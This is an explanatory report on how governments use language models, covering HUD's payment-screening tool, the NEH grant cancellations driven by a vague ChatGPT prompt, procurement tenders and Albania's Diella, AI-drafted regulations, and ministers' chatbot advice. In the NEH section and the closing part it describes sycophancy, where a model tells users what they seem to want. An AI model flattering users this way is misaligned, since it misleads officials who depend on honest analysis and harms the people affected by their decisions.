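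There is a strong case for some such tool, because nobody can read the paperwork behind $77 billion by hand, and an agency that doesn't know what its grantees buy can't tell waste from good work. The disagreement is mostly about what a flag would show. Dennis gave the example of one grantee paying $1 per foot for lumber and another, in a different state, paying $10 for the same type. Both numbers might be right, he said, "but there's an inefficiency in there somewhere". The price difference alone doesn't show that. One grantee may be rebuilding after a hurricane, when demand for lumber is high across the region, or working where delivery is expensive. A person in the nonprofit housing sector told FedScoop that favouring the lowest price disadvantages organisations that take on more difficult projects. The tenfold difference is a good reason to ask the grantee for an explanation before deciding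 whether to hold back money.

Sharon Cornelissen of the Consumer Federation of America, who once worked on a HUD-funded study, worries about losing experienced grant officers who can allow some flexibility. She also points out that a small housing organisation can't hire a consultant to fit its paperwork to requirements it can't see. At the 2% rate of wrong flags from the example above, even an organisation that submits only 50 proper invoices a year has about a 64% chance of at least one wrong flag (1 − 0.98⁵⁰, if the errors are independent). A city government can hand the problem to its finance department, but a charity with four employees may have only the person who runs the shelter to deal with it.

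Dennis wrote to Senator Elizabeth Warren that the system's AI components would "support — not replace" the judgment of staff and program offices, but he acknowledged that the procedures weren't final. FedScoop's source at HUD said that a data science team in the chief financial officer's office would monitor the tool and that a human would make any final decision. A data scientist can find out how often the tool misreads an invoice, but a program officer is more likely to know whether a particular tribe had to pay $10 for lumber, so it matters which of them makes the decision.

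Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, thinks the tool is "pretty clearly" high-impact, the US federal category for AI uses that must meet minimum risk-management practices. HUD should have those practices in place by the launch. None of the dozens of housing organisations and think tanks that FedScoop contacted in September knew the tool existed, so any preparation among grantees was starting late.

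Contracts will be harder to screen than invoices. A 60-page maintenance contract might have a ceiling of $5 million, a guaranteed minimum of $50,000 and an amendment that changed both figures. A language model asked to extract "the value" must pick one. If the software passes on only the first few pages of a long document, the model may never receive the page with the right number, but it can still produce an answer that sounds confident. An official who reads "$5,000,000, possibly unnecessary" in a spreadsheet can't see either problem. The office can avoid wrong amounts by using the figures in its own payment records. Necessity is harder to judge, because a contract describes what the supplier will do but usually not whether the office could manage without it.

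### How ChatGPT screened humanities grants

FedScoop also reports a fear that HUD's tool could enable politically motivated decisions. Something like this had already happened at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, archives and museums. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), Judge McMahon reconstructed the events from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

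An application to the NEH normally goes through outside reviewers, staff, a council of private citizens and then the chair, who holds the legal power to award grants. The agency very rarely cancelled a grant after awarding it. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, remembered "a couple" of cancellations, and in the examples he recalled, the recipient had broken the terms of the grant.

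In early 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House unit set up to cut spending, met the agency's leaders. Neither man had previous experience in government, running grants or judging humanities projects. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality", "melting pot" and "gay", and had grouped the results under headings such as "Craziest Grants".

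Fox then used ChatGPT to look through the grants that staff had rated not applicable for connections with DEI that they hadn't found. This second check could add grants to the list but not remove any. He pasted each description after the same prompt, in which he asked "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told ChatGPT to "[r]espond factually in less than 120 characters" and to begin with "Yes." or "No.", "followed by a brief explanation".

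Nearly every part of that prompt encouraged a careless yes. Fox didn't define DEI, and he testified that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. The words "relate at all" meant that a passing mention was enough. The 120-character limit left room for about 20 words. And because a language model writes its answer from beginning to end, it wrote the explanation after the "Yes" or "No". Unless a model works through the question before it starts to answer, the explanation can only justify an answer it has already given.

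ChatGPT received only a brief prompt and, for each grant, the short description in the agency's spreadsheet. Fox and Cavanaugh read the same descriptions and didn't open the applications, the reviewers' comments or the projects' websites. Cavanaugh testified that he considered the descriptions thorough.

ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum's new pavilion because the museum wanted to offer an "inclusive" experience. It also answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and for a project to digitise old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. It wrote a one-sentence summary of a history project on how the plastics industry changed city building codes, and added "#DEI". Two projects about veterans come closest to a controlled comparison. ChatGPT answered yes for one that would have held discussions about Chinese American veterans. It answered no for one that would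 have had veterans and residents of West Texas read books about war, because the project "focuses on veterans".

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. This is possible, since language models tend to agree with their users. But the wording of the question may be enough to explain the answers, since almost any humanities project relates in some way to culture or identity. Running the same descriptions through a prompt with a proper definition would have helped to separate the two explanations. The judge also chose the examples in the opinion, so they don't give an error rate.

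It isn't clear that anyone could calculate an error rate for this screening, because there is no correct answer to whether a project relates at all to DEI when the term is undefined. By contrast, an auditor can usually establish whether an agency paid the same invoice twice. One grant was for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black citizens of Louisiana in 1873. Fox testified that ChatGPT had rightly called it DEI because "[i]t's focused on a singular race". The agency's acting chairman disagreed. Neither could point to a definition that would settle the matter, and a more capable model would have had the same difficulty.

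### The chairman's objections and his signature

Fox copied ChatGPT's answers word for word into his spreadsheets, in a column headed "DEI Rationale", and combined them with the staff's ratings. The resulting lists went to Michael McDonald, the acting chairman. Nobody told him how Fox had produced the rationales. He later testified that he hadn't known Fox used ChatGPT and didn't think AI was an appropriate tool for choosing which grants to cancel.

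McDonald did not know that software had written the rationales, but he still noticed problems with some of them. On 1 April he wrote to Fox that where a rationale showed no DEI component, "there is no justification for canceling the project's funding". When shown examples under oath, he said that one rationale, for a project to digitise old books with movable flaps, "mischaracterizes the grant". The model's short explanations therefore gave an official something he could test, which is one of the benefits that Rystrøm and colleagues hoped for.

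In the same email McDonald wrote that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox both rejected the recommendation. The day before that email, Fox had told McDonald that they were "getting pressure from the top" and had invited him to say if he was "no longer interested". Cavanaugh admitted that no such pressure had come from the White House or its budget office, and called Fox's message a "time pressure tactic".

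Fox carried out most of the cancellations on 2 April. DOGE staff wrote the notices and sent them from email addresses outside the agency's official channels. The notices ended with "/s/ Michael McDonald", the usual form of an electronic signature. McDonald had allowed the use of his name but hadn't typed it, and he presumed that the people at DOGE had. This was worse than a nominal sign-off, in which the official hasn't examined the decision, because McDonald's name went on the notices even though he had examined some of the reasons and objected to them.

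The agency cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. DOGE's lists marked about 1,477 for cancellation, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, many of them for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) treats ChatGPT's answers as the basis for all the cancellations, but McMahon ties only 1,057 of them to the DEI label. The other grants, roughly 400, were cancelled without that label because they dated from the previous administration. The label was enough to end a grant, since Cavanaugh testified that nothing related to DEI could be on the list to keep, but grants without it had little protection. Even a perfectly accurate screen would have saved few grants unless the people using it had also been willing to keep the ones it cleared.

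The recipients couldn't have learned any of this from their letters. The version McMahon reproduces is a form letter that cites the agency's priorities and the President's agenda but gives no reason for ending the particular grant. A museum that knew its whaling exhibition had lost its funding because of the word "inclusive" could have replied to that, but it could do little with a statement that its grant "no longer effectuates the agency's needs and priorities". The government initially gave the court 27 documents as its record of the decision, and none of them mentioned ChatGPT. It produced about 3,700 more after McMahon ordered it to complete the record.

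### What the court decided

On 7 May 2026 McMahon, who sits on the federal trial court in Manhattan, ruled for the recipients on three grounds.

The first ground was free speech. McMahon held that officials had cancelled the grants because they disliked the viewpoint that DEI stands for, or because they associated the grants with President Biden. The government can decide what it wants to say, and Congress can decide which activities to fund, but NEH grants support what scholars and museums want to say. The second ground was the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Fox's search terms and ChatGPT's rationales had singled out projects because they concerned Black, Jewish, Asian American or Indigenous people, or women, and the government fell far short of justifying this. The third ground was that DOGE had no legal power over the grants. Congress had given that authority to the NEH's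 chair, and the President's orders gave DOGE only an advisory role.

McMahon rejected McDonald's testimony that he had been "the final decider". If true, it would have defeated the third ground, because the right official would have made the decision. But McDonald couldn't explain why some grants were kept and others cut, he had conceded in emails that the decision was DOGE's, and DOGE had overruled him. McMahon called his name on the letters "a fig leaf". An authorised official's signature is normally good evidence that he made the decision, but here the emails and testimony outweighed it.

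The government also argued that any discrimination in the labels was ChatGPT's doing. McMahon replied that lawyers punished for filing citations invented by AI could have made the same excuse, but that most had accepted their punishment instead. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers. Fox described those answers as an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government's lawyers could name one grant that he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT. More generally, McMahon reasoned that when the government adopts a model's classifications in its official actions, they are the government's own for constitutional purposes. That reasoning would apply even if Fox had carefully reread every rationale and agreed with it.

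McMahon faulted the cancelling of grants for their viewpoint, and did not hold that agencies may not use language models or that using ChatGPT was unlawful in itself. The violations would have been the same if Fox had given his question to interns or if every label had been accurate, so a better model would not have prevented them.

McMahon also didn't decide whether cancelling grants in bulk, without looking at each one, was "arbitrary and capricious", as the recipients had argued. American agencies must give reasoned explanations for what they do, and courts can set aside decisions on that ground. This was the most important question for ordinary uses of language models, and a ruling might have shown how far an agency can rely on a model's 20-word answer to a vague question. She didn't reach it because recent emergency orders of the Supreme Court have made it unclear whether trial courts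 can hear such claims about grants, and the other grounds already gave the recipients the same relief.

The government must withdraw the notices and tell every affected recipient about the ruling. It may not cancel the grants again on similar grounds or use the cancellations as a reason to spend the money elsewhere. But McMahon didn't order it to pay anybody immediately, so a scholar who had already taken a year's unpaid leave could still be waiting for the grant after winning the case. Recipients who want to enforce a contractual right to payment may have to go to a different court.

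### How far the case reaches

The NEH case is a poor guide to how well officials review a model's output, because McDonald couldn't change the result. Even a reviewer who caught every bad rationale couldn't have changed it. Most officials who sign off on a flagged invoice, however, can clear the flag, and nobody will send the letter without their approval. If they let mistakes through, it will more often be because they lack time or information, or trust the screening too much.

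The legal grounds are also narrower than the headlines suggest. Purchases of goods such as lumber seldom involve a viewpoint, so the free-speech ruling has little to do with most payments. Few agencies let outsiders overrule the official in charge, so that ground would rarely apply either. The ruling also comes from a trial court, so other judges may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

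The reasoning about responsibility probably applies more widely. If HUD withholds a payment because its tool misread a contract, a court would seem to have little reason to hold anyone else responsible for the error. The same reasoning applies to the wording of the question given to the tool. Whoever writes "does this spending look excessive?" makes a policy choice that will affect thousands of recipients, and the official who reviews the flags one by one may never see that wording. At the NEH, the prompt did more to determine the outcome than any rationale, and the official whose name went on the letters didn't know there was a prompt.

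Ascher concludes that agencies should use language models only as far as accountable officials can meaningfully review and validate the work. For screening, this could mean that officials test the question on a few hundred records with known answers before the launch, check every flag before stopping any money, and sample the unflagged records. It can't mean rereading all 1,000,000 payments, which would make the screen unnecessary. Fox's question would have failed at the initial test, because nobody could have supplied the known answers.

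Ascher also notes that the government's motive rarely appears so plainly in the evidence. An official who reads 1,000 descriptions and cancels the ones he dislikes may leave no record of his reasons. Fox's spreadsheet preserved the question and the answers, but some of the men's messages on Signal, an app that can delete messages automatically, were gone by the time of the lawsuit. If an agency keeps its prompts and outputs, recipients and courts can examine them, although at the NEH this took a lawsuit and a court order.

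The most useful thing to find out about HUD's tool is who can release a payment after the tool flags it. If a program officer who knows the grantee can release it even when the finance office's data team disagrees, the officer's review can change the result. An officer who can only send the finance office a recommendation is closer to McDonald's position, however carefully he or she reads the invoice.

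## Drafting tenders, rules and decision letters

Language models can affect an office's choice of supplier as well as its later checks on invoices. Offices can use them to write the tender, the document that sets out what the office wants to buy and how it will compare bids. A tender can determine much of the result before any bid arrives, just as Fox's prompt largely determined which humanities grants would survive. A draft regulation or refusal letter likewise reaches the official as a finished text, with several of the choices already made.

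### One purchase, step by step

Suppose a town wants to hire a firm to maintain the 40 lifts in its public housing. A purchasing officer uses a language model at every step and edits what it writes. Procedures differ between countries, but larger purchases usually follow steps like these.

| Step | What the office supplies | What the model writes | What the draft can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of need | Tenants' complaints and last year's repair log | A description of the problem | Whether the town wants faster repairs or fewer breakdowns |
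| Market research | Suppliers' websites and brochures | A comparison of services and prices | Which kinds of service the town considers |
| Specification | The statement of need and an old tender | A list of what the supplier must do and have | Who may bid at all |
| Award criteria and weights | The specification and the budget | The criteria, with a percentage for each | How much extra the town will pay for a better service |
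| Contract clauses | A template and the specification | Terms on payment, penalties and ending the contract | Who pays when a lift stays broken |
| Questions from bidders | The questions and the tender | Answers that go to all bidders | How strictly the town reads its own requirements |
| Bid evaluation | The bids and the criteria | Summaries, perhaps with proposed scores | Which promises in a bid earn points |
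| Award memo | The scores and the evaluators' notes | The reasons for choosing the winner | What the signing official learns about the choice |

The early drafts matter most because officials take them as given in later steps. If the statement of need describes the problem as slow repairs, the specification will require a quick call-out service, and perhaps nobody will ask whether half the lifts need new motors. If the officer pastes in one supplier's brochure as market research, the model may turn that supplier's selling points into requirements and tilt the result.

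Purchasing officers made careless choices before they had language models, often by copying the last tender. But a colleague may remember the reason for a copied requirement, whereas a model may propose a 70% weight for price only because that is common in similar documents. If many towns use the same model, they may get similar defaults, and the same kind of firm could lose in all of them.

### How one line can pick the winner

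Two firms bid for the lift contract. Alder asks for £400,000 a year and Birch for £480,000. The town gives the lowest price 100 points and scores any other price as the lowest price divided by that price, times 100, so Alder gets 100 and Birch gets 83.3. The evaluators then read the maintenance plans and give Alder 60 points for quality and Birch 85. If *p* is the weight on price, Alder's lead over Birch is

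(100*p* + 60(1 − *p*)) − (83.3*p* + 85(1 − *p*)) = 41.7*p* − 25

The lead is zero when *p* is 0.6.

| Weight on price | Alder's total | Birch's total | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 88.0 | 83.8 | Alder |
| 60% | 84.0 | 84.0 | Tie |
| 50% | 80.0 | 84.2 | Birch |

A requirement can affect the result even more than the weights do. If the model copies a line from the old tender that asks for five years' experience, and Birch has been in business for four, Birch can't bid and Alder wins whatever the weights are.

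After that, the evaluators can score the plans fairly, the arithmetic can be right and the award memo can describe it accurately. The official who signs sees 88.0 points against 83.8, or a single eligible bid, and won't find a mistake by checking the file again. Before the town publishes the tender, somebody has to ask why price counts for 70%, because procurement law generally stops a buyer from changing the criteria once the bids are in. The officer could also invent three plausible bids beforehand and score them under several weights to see how much the result depends on the percentage.

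Bidders use language models too. The UK Cabinet Office's Procurement Policy Note 017 (2025) doesn't forbid this and advises buyers to plan for more activity as bids become easier to write. More bids would give the town a stronger reason to have a model summarise or score them, and the evaluators might then read little of the original plans.

### Albania's "Diella"

On 11 September 2025, Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI system with the avatar of a woman in traditional dress, as a state minister overseeing public procurement, according to EUISS (2025), the European Union's security studies institute. Diella began as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's public services website (McGill International Review, *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*).

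Rama said that 95% of procurement would go through AI. Lajmifundit's *Detaje/ Si qeveria Rama 4 do t'ia kalojë prokurimet publike, Inteligjencës Artificiale* describes a plan to remove officials from bid evaluation, except for one official's final signature. That signature would be close to nominal, because an official who took no part in comparing the bids would have little basis for refusing to sign.

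Taking people out of bid evaluation is meant to curb corruption in a country with a long record of procurement scandals. An evaluator who doesn't score bids can't sell a high score, and a standard procedure leaves less room for favours. But a corrupt official could still steer the lift contract to a favoured firm, without touching the scores, by influencing the experience requirement, the weights or the prompt. Automating the evaluation may therefore just move the bribe to an earlier step.

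Diella's legal role was smaller than the one announced. A decree of 19 September 2025 made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual ministry", and AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* concludes that Diella is not really part of the government. Fortune (2025) reported that parliament approved the cabinet's programme with 82 of 140 votes while the opposition boycotted. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Diella was less a technical milestone than a political distraction.

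The technical work has taken much longer than the appointment. By May 2026 Albanian experts had written 450 pages of specifications for an electronic procurement system with AI. The World Bank had cleared them, and Rama said the government was ready to start building, according to Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*. The economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by autumn 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

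Koha Jonë's *Rama prezanton sistemin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026) reports that Rama presented a new model of centralised purchasing on 17 November 2026. AI will analyse risk and prepare documents, and Diella will manage a virtual file on each business so that firms no longer have to collect paperwork for every bid. Work on the system was only beginning, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reports that Rama also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement processes, and promised that anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand.

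Fourteen months after Diella's appointment, the procurement system was still a plan. The promised manual checks improve on the original idea, but they will protect bidders only if somebody has time to do them before the official signs. In the lift example the documents decided the winner, so it matters who writes and tests the system, even if it only prepares documents and doesn't judge bids. OCCRP, a network of investigative journalists, has reported that the agency that created Diella is under investigation over rigged tenders, according to 24 Orë's *OCCRP*.

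### Regulations from Gemini

A US agency that wants to make a regulation usually publishes a proposal first. The proposal contains the text of the rule and a preamble, which explains the legal basis, the evidence and the reasons. The public comments on the proposal, and the agency considers the comments and answers the significant ones when it publishes the final rule. If somebody sues, a court reads the agency's explanation to judge whether the rule is arbitrary.

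In January 2026 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with its version of Google's Gemini. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. According to meeting notes, he said "We want good enough." He also said getting a draft rule out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes.

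The department has a reasonable case for speed. Complex rules can take months or years, and a delayed safety rule leaves travellers exposed to the danger it is meant to reduce. Its workforce of 57,000 has also lost almost 4,000 people during Trump's second term, including more than 100 lawyers. But Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America sees the loss of experts across government as a reason for caution. The same staff losses that increase the department's need for fast drafts leave it with fewer experienced people to check them.

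At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. He asked the audience for a topic and typed in some keywords, and Gemini produced what looked like a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the legally binding text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. An employee also remembered the presenter calling most of what goes into preambles "word salad". Agencies use preambles to explain their rules to the public and the courts, and a court can strike down a rule that is poorly explained.

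In *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand*, the administrative law scholar Bridget Dooling argues that, apart from the risk of mistakes, officials who have a duty to give reasons can't hand the writing of those reasons to outsiders, including contractors and AI systems. Her reason is that people think as they write. Judges sometimes find that an opinion "won't write", meaning they see the flaw in their view only when they try to put it into words. An official who doesn't write the reasons can easily skip that thinking.

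Dooling thinks editing a machine's draft doesn't solve the problem, because a busy official will be tempted to accept its framing. Suppose a draft rule on train brakes compares the cost of two inspection schedules. An editor may correct every figure without asking whether new brakes would be better than more inspections. Human drafts also frame a question, but Dooling accepts that senior officials have always relied on them. She treats a rule as the work of the whole agency, so a cabinet secretary needn't write it, but she wants somebody inside the agency to have done the thinking.

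Her argument is most persuasive for passages that involve a choice between safety, cost and other values. It seems too strict for routine passages, such as a summary of the rule's history, where an official can check the draft against a few documents. But a model writes both kinds in the same confident tone, so the agency has to decide in advance which passages its staff will write.

American courts already require agencies that rely on mathematical models to explain their assumptions and defend their methods. In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis infer that an agency using a language model must explain how it chose the model, what prompts it used and how it validated the output. They also argue that an agency has to deliberate over a policy before it can explain it. DOGE, the cost-cutting unit involved in the grant cancellations, once proposed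 12 minutes of human review for each AI-generated proposal to repeal rules. Ascher and Lewis think that approving a model's choice so quickly would abandon the duty to deliberate and could lead a court to find the stated reasons "contrived".

The DOGE proposal allowed an official 0.01 seconds to review each public comment, or 200 seconds for 20,000 comments. A model can usefully group 15,000 copies of the same letter, but the most important comment may be a single engineer's warning that a part fails in cold weather. A federal appeals court has said that relying on "severely skewed" staff summaries may breach the duty to consider comments. Ascher and Lewis see the same risk in a model's summaries, and add that a prompt could leave a model unable to question the agency's premise. This second argument is legally weaker because courts require very strong proof that an official's mind was closed,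 and Ascher and Lewis know of no case that has met that standard.

Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional and accept that near-automatic approval may prove unrealistic. DOGE's former general counsel has written that agencies still need human lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work. The Environmental Protection Agency plans to sort comments with AI but says people will supervise the process. Both statements leave open how much of a rule a model may write.

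It is unclear how far the DOT has gone since. ProPublica's source said that the department had already used AI to draft a then-unpublished aviation rule. Two administration technology officials doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider effort, and one called it "very much a marketing thing". By September 2026 Dooling called the use of AI to write regulations "no longer hypothetical". She points out that agencies don't acknowledge using AI in specific rules and that the text can pass undetected, according to the abstract of her new paper in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn rules linked to AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). But people will struggle to challenge the use of AI if they can't tell which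 rules were written with it.

In October 2026 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedures, began a study of how agencies process comments, including with algorithmic tools. The study may make the treatment of comments clearer, but the Conference's recommendations don't bind agencies, according to Legal 500's *The Administrative Conference Of The United States Seeks Input* (2026).

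### Why a fluent draft is slow to check

Suppose Gemini writes a 40-page preamble that relies on 120 sources. An official who takes 10 minutes to find each source and compare it with the draft will need 20 hours. In DOGE's 12 minutes, the official could check only one source. If reading the sources and writing the preamble without the model would take 40 hours, the model can save at most 20, and less if the official finds mistakes and has to rewrite the argument.

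Checking a sample is quicker but less reliable. If 5 of the 120 references are wrong and the official checks 20 at random, there is about a 40% chance that all 20 will be correct. Errors are also easier to miss in good prose, because people often take clumsy writing as a sign that the author didn't understand the subject, and a language model's writing is rarely clumsy.

Lawyers who draft bills for the US House of Representatives often spend more time repairing AI-written bills than they would need to write them from scratch, according to Politico interviews summarised in Realtid's *"Skrämmande"*. A former head of their office said that models struggle to tell whether a sum of money is legally a tax deduction, an exemption or a grant. A draft that defines "state" as the 50 states may shut Washington, D.C., and tribal nations out of a programme, and an official can't find that mistake by checking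 references. The time comparison comes from interviews rather than measurements. The interviews concern Congress rather than agencies, but the drafting work is much the same.

House rules require a human to review the final text of legislation. But the office of Representative Anna Paulina Luna published an amendment summary that still contained the words "Claude responded:", as The New Republic's *Tommy Tuberville Brags He Talks to ChatGPT* reports. Most of the congressional staff the Washington Post interviewed didn't know the rules.

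Invented references are the best-known failure. A language model can combine a real researcher, a real journal and a suitable title into a paper that doesn't exist. The news site NOTUS found that a White House report on children's health, published in May 2025, cited several nonexistent studies. The White House blamed formatting problems and issued a corrected version, but it didn't confirm that a language model was the cause.

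An Australian case from the same year is clearer. A government department paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the automated system that penalises welfare recipients. An academic noticed that the report cited works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version, published in October 2025, that it had used a language model, and it agreed to repay part of the fee. The department said that the recommendations hadn't changed. They may well have been sound, but a reader trying to check them would have looked for evidence that didn't exist.

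Invented references are among the easier errors to catch, because an official or a simple program can check whether a paper exists. It takes much longer to discover that a real paper doesn't support the sentence that cites it. An office can reduce this work by giving the model only documents the office has already collected and asking for a page number with each claim, but an official still has to read the page to check that it supports the claim.

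### Reasons before and after a decision

The most important thing to check a decision letter against is the official's own reasoning, which may not be in the file. Suppose an official reads the file of the warehouse worker with the back injury, concludes from both doctors' letters that the man can do desk work, and writes three lines of notes. A language model turns the notes into a clear letter. The official may have misjudged the medical evidence, but the letter gives the actual reasons for the refusal, so the man can answer them.

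Suppose the official decides to refuse because the claim came from a queue labelled "doubtful", and asks the model to "write a letter refusing this claim, with reasons". The model finds a missed medical appointment in the file and builds the letter around it. Every sentence in the letter may be true, but the appointment had nothing to do with the decision. If the claimant appeals with proof that he was in hospital that day, his appeal will not address the real reason for the refusal, and the office can ask the model for another letter with different reasons.

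American law requires an agency to give the reasons on which it actually acted. Ascher and Lewis quote the rule that these grounds must be "clearly disclosed and adequately sustained". A letter written to justify a decision already made can satisfy a reader without meeting that rule. At the humanities agency, for example, people who were already looking for grants to cancel used ChatGPT to produce rationales.

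Officials wrote reasons to fit their decisions long before language models, and readers often can't tell from the letter. But writing the reasons took some effort, and an official who struggled to fill half a page might notice that the case for refusal was weak. This is Dooling's point about writing, applied to a single claim. A model can fill the page for almost any outcome. An office can test this by asking a model for two letters from the same file, one granting the claim and one refusing it. If both are convincing, the quality of the letter is little evidence of whether the decision is right.

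A dated note of the official's own reasons, made before the model writes anything, would be better evidence of what happened. The prompt would also be better evidence, since one such as "write a letter refusing this claim" shows that the decision came first. But offices may not keep the prompt. The US National Archives told agencies in 2026 that they need not keep records of AI used for "personal convenience" (Will, 2026, *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*). If an office treats drafting help as a convenience, a claimant who appeals may get the letter but not the prompt.

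## Advising ministers and senior officials

Somebody has usually settled the outcome before an official needs a decision letter, but advice comes earlier, when a minister may not yet know what the choices are. A language model that supplies or compares those choices can influence the result even if the minister reads the whole briefing, disagrees with parts of it and makes the final decision.

### How advice narrows a choice

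A briefing leaves out most of what people know about its subject. The writer picks a few facts and lists the options they seem to support. A busy reader may give most attention to the first option. The writer also indicates how good the evidence is, with phrases such as "studies consistently show" or "early results suggest". The minister makes a real choice, but only among the options listed.

Much of the narrowing can come from how the question is worded. For example, the office of an education minister who is worried about pupils missing school could put the problem to a model in two ways.

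| Question to the model | Options it might list |
|---|---|
| "How can we enforce school attendance?" | Higher fines for parents; earlier warning letters; more attendance officers; rewards for full attendance |
| "What keeps pupils away from school, and what would help?" | Free bus passes; counselling for anxious pupils; catch-up lessons after illness; action against bullying |

The first question is worded as if absence were rule-breaking, so the options are mostly ways to enforce the rule. A minister who sees only that list can compare fines with warning letters and never consider bus passes. Neither list includes leaving the policy alone, because both questions presuppose that the minister will act. A human adviser might write the same lists, but one who knew the area might add that many of the absent pupils live on a bus route that closed last year. A model could include that fact only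 if someone had supplied it.

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2025) to a freedom of information request contains the questions that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, put to ChatGPT as a minister. He asked why AI adoption was "so slow" among small and medium-sized businesses. ChatGPT's answer listed ten reasons, including cost and a shortage of skills, without a figure or a source for any of them. The answer didn't address whether adoption was slow, or compared with what. It added five solutions that Kyle hadn't requested, including government grants and collaborations with technology companies.

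All five solutions were ways to increase adoption. Yet two of the ten reasons were cost and doubtful returns, so some small firms may be better off waiting. A junior official could have written much the same list, and nothing in the record shows that it affected a policy.

### What ministers have said, and what the records show

Kyle's released history has only seven questions. Apart from the one about businesses, he asked about podcasts he might appear on, the meaning of "digital inclusion", antimatter and quantum physics. He did not ask ChatGPT to recommend a policy in any of these. According to an earlier *Response* (2025), the department had refused to release his full chat history a month before, so the seven may not be typical of how he used ChatGPT.

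His successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, hadn't used chatbots for ministerial business since their appointments in September 2025, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026). A government spokesperson said AI tools support the work that ministers direct. A minister who doesn't use a chatbot can therefore still read advice that a model helped to write. Redbox, the British government's chatbot, had more than 6,000 users and handled 30,000 messages a week in the summer of 2025, before the government retired it in favour of commercial products.

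*AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) reports that Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper in August 2025 that he often used AI for a second opinion. His examples were "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" His spokesman said that no sensitive information went into the tools and that the questions concerned general considerations, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN.

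Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told *Die Zeit* that he often used chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts, typically asking for two or three more ideas and going through four or five rounds. But when the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his function as minister. AlgorithmWatch argues in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* that a minister's thinking about digital policy is hard to separate from his job. The ministry may be distinguishing official from personal use, but that would let a minister keep advice out of the public record by calling it personal. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has also described trying an AI tool, which he didn't name, on a pension bill and being astonished that it offered specific wording.

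Freedom of information laws are less useful for finding out how officials use language models for advice than for routine tasks. Pennsylvania's open records office largely upheld the governor's refusal to release state employees' ChatGPT logs, according to WVIA's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials' AI conversations may be limited* (2026). The governor's office had argued that the chats were personal working papers or internal deliberations before a decision, and a request for policy advice fits the second description well. In Washington state, which has a more open law, a reporter obtained thousands of pages of chats from local governments, which showed staff drafting speeches, replies to residents and letters seeking funding. No federal appeals court has yet ruled on whether US officials' ChatGPT histories count as agency records, according to National Law Review's *Are ChatGPT Records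 Subject to FOIA?*.

### The 2025 tariff formula

AlgorithmWatch suspects that Trump administration officials took a tariff formula from a chatbot and ignored the warnings that came with it, but admits that the claim is "unprovable". The tariffs, announced in April 2025, covered imports from many countries, and some of the rates looked strange, including high ones for very poor countries. AlgorithmWatch reports that observers worked out a formula that would produce the rates, and that several chatbots offered the same formula when asked how to solve trade deficits. The chatbots also warned that it was simplistic and risky.

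The evidence is the match between the formula and the chatbots' answers. They would match if an official had copied a chatbot, but also if officials had worked out the same simple calculation themselves or found it in the kind of text the chatbots learned from. People who already knew the formula may also have worded their questions in a way that brought it out. A saved prompt, an early draft or sworn testimony could show what happened. The lawsuit over the humanities grants produced evidence of this kind, but AlgorithmWatch cites none for the tariffs.

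### Advice that suits the person asking

Language models tend to agree with whoever is asking, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Part of the cause may be the training that makes models useful, in which people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the ones people prefer. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) cites Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in several leading models and linked it to people's preference for answers that match their own views.

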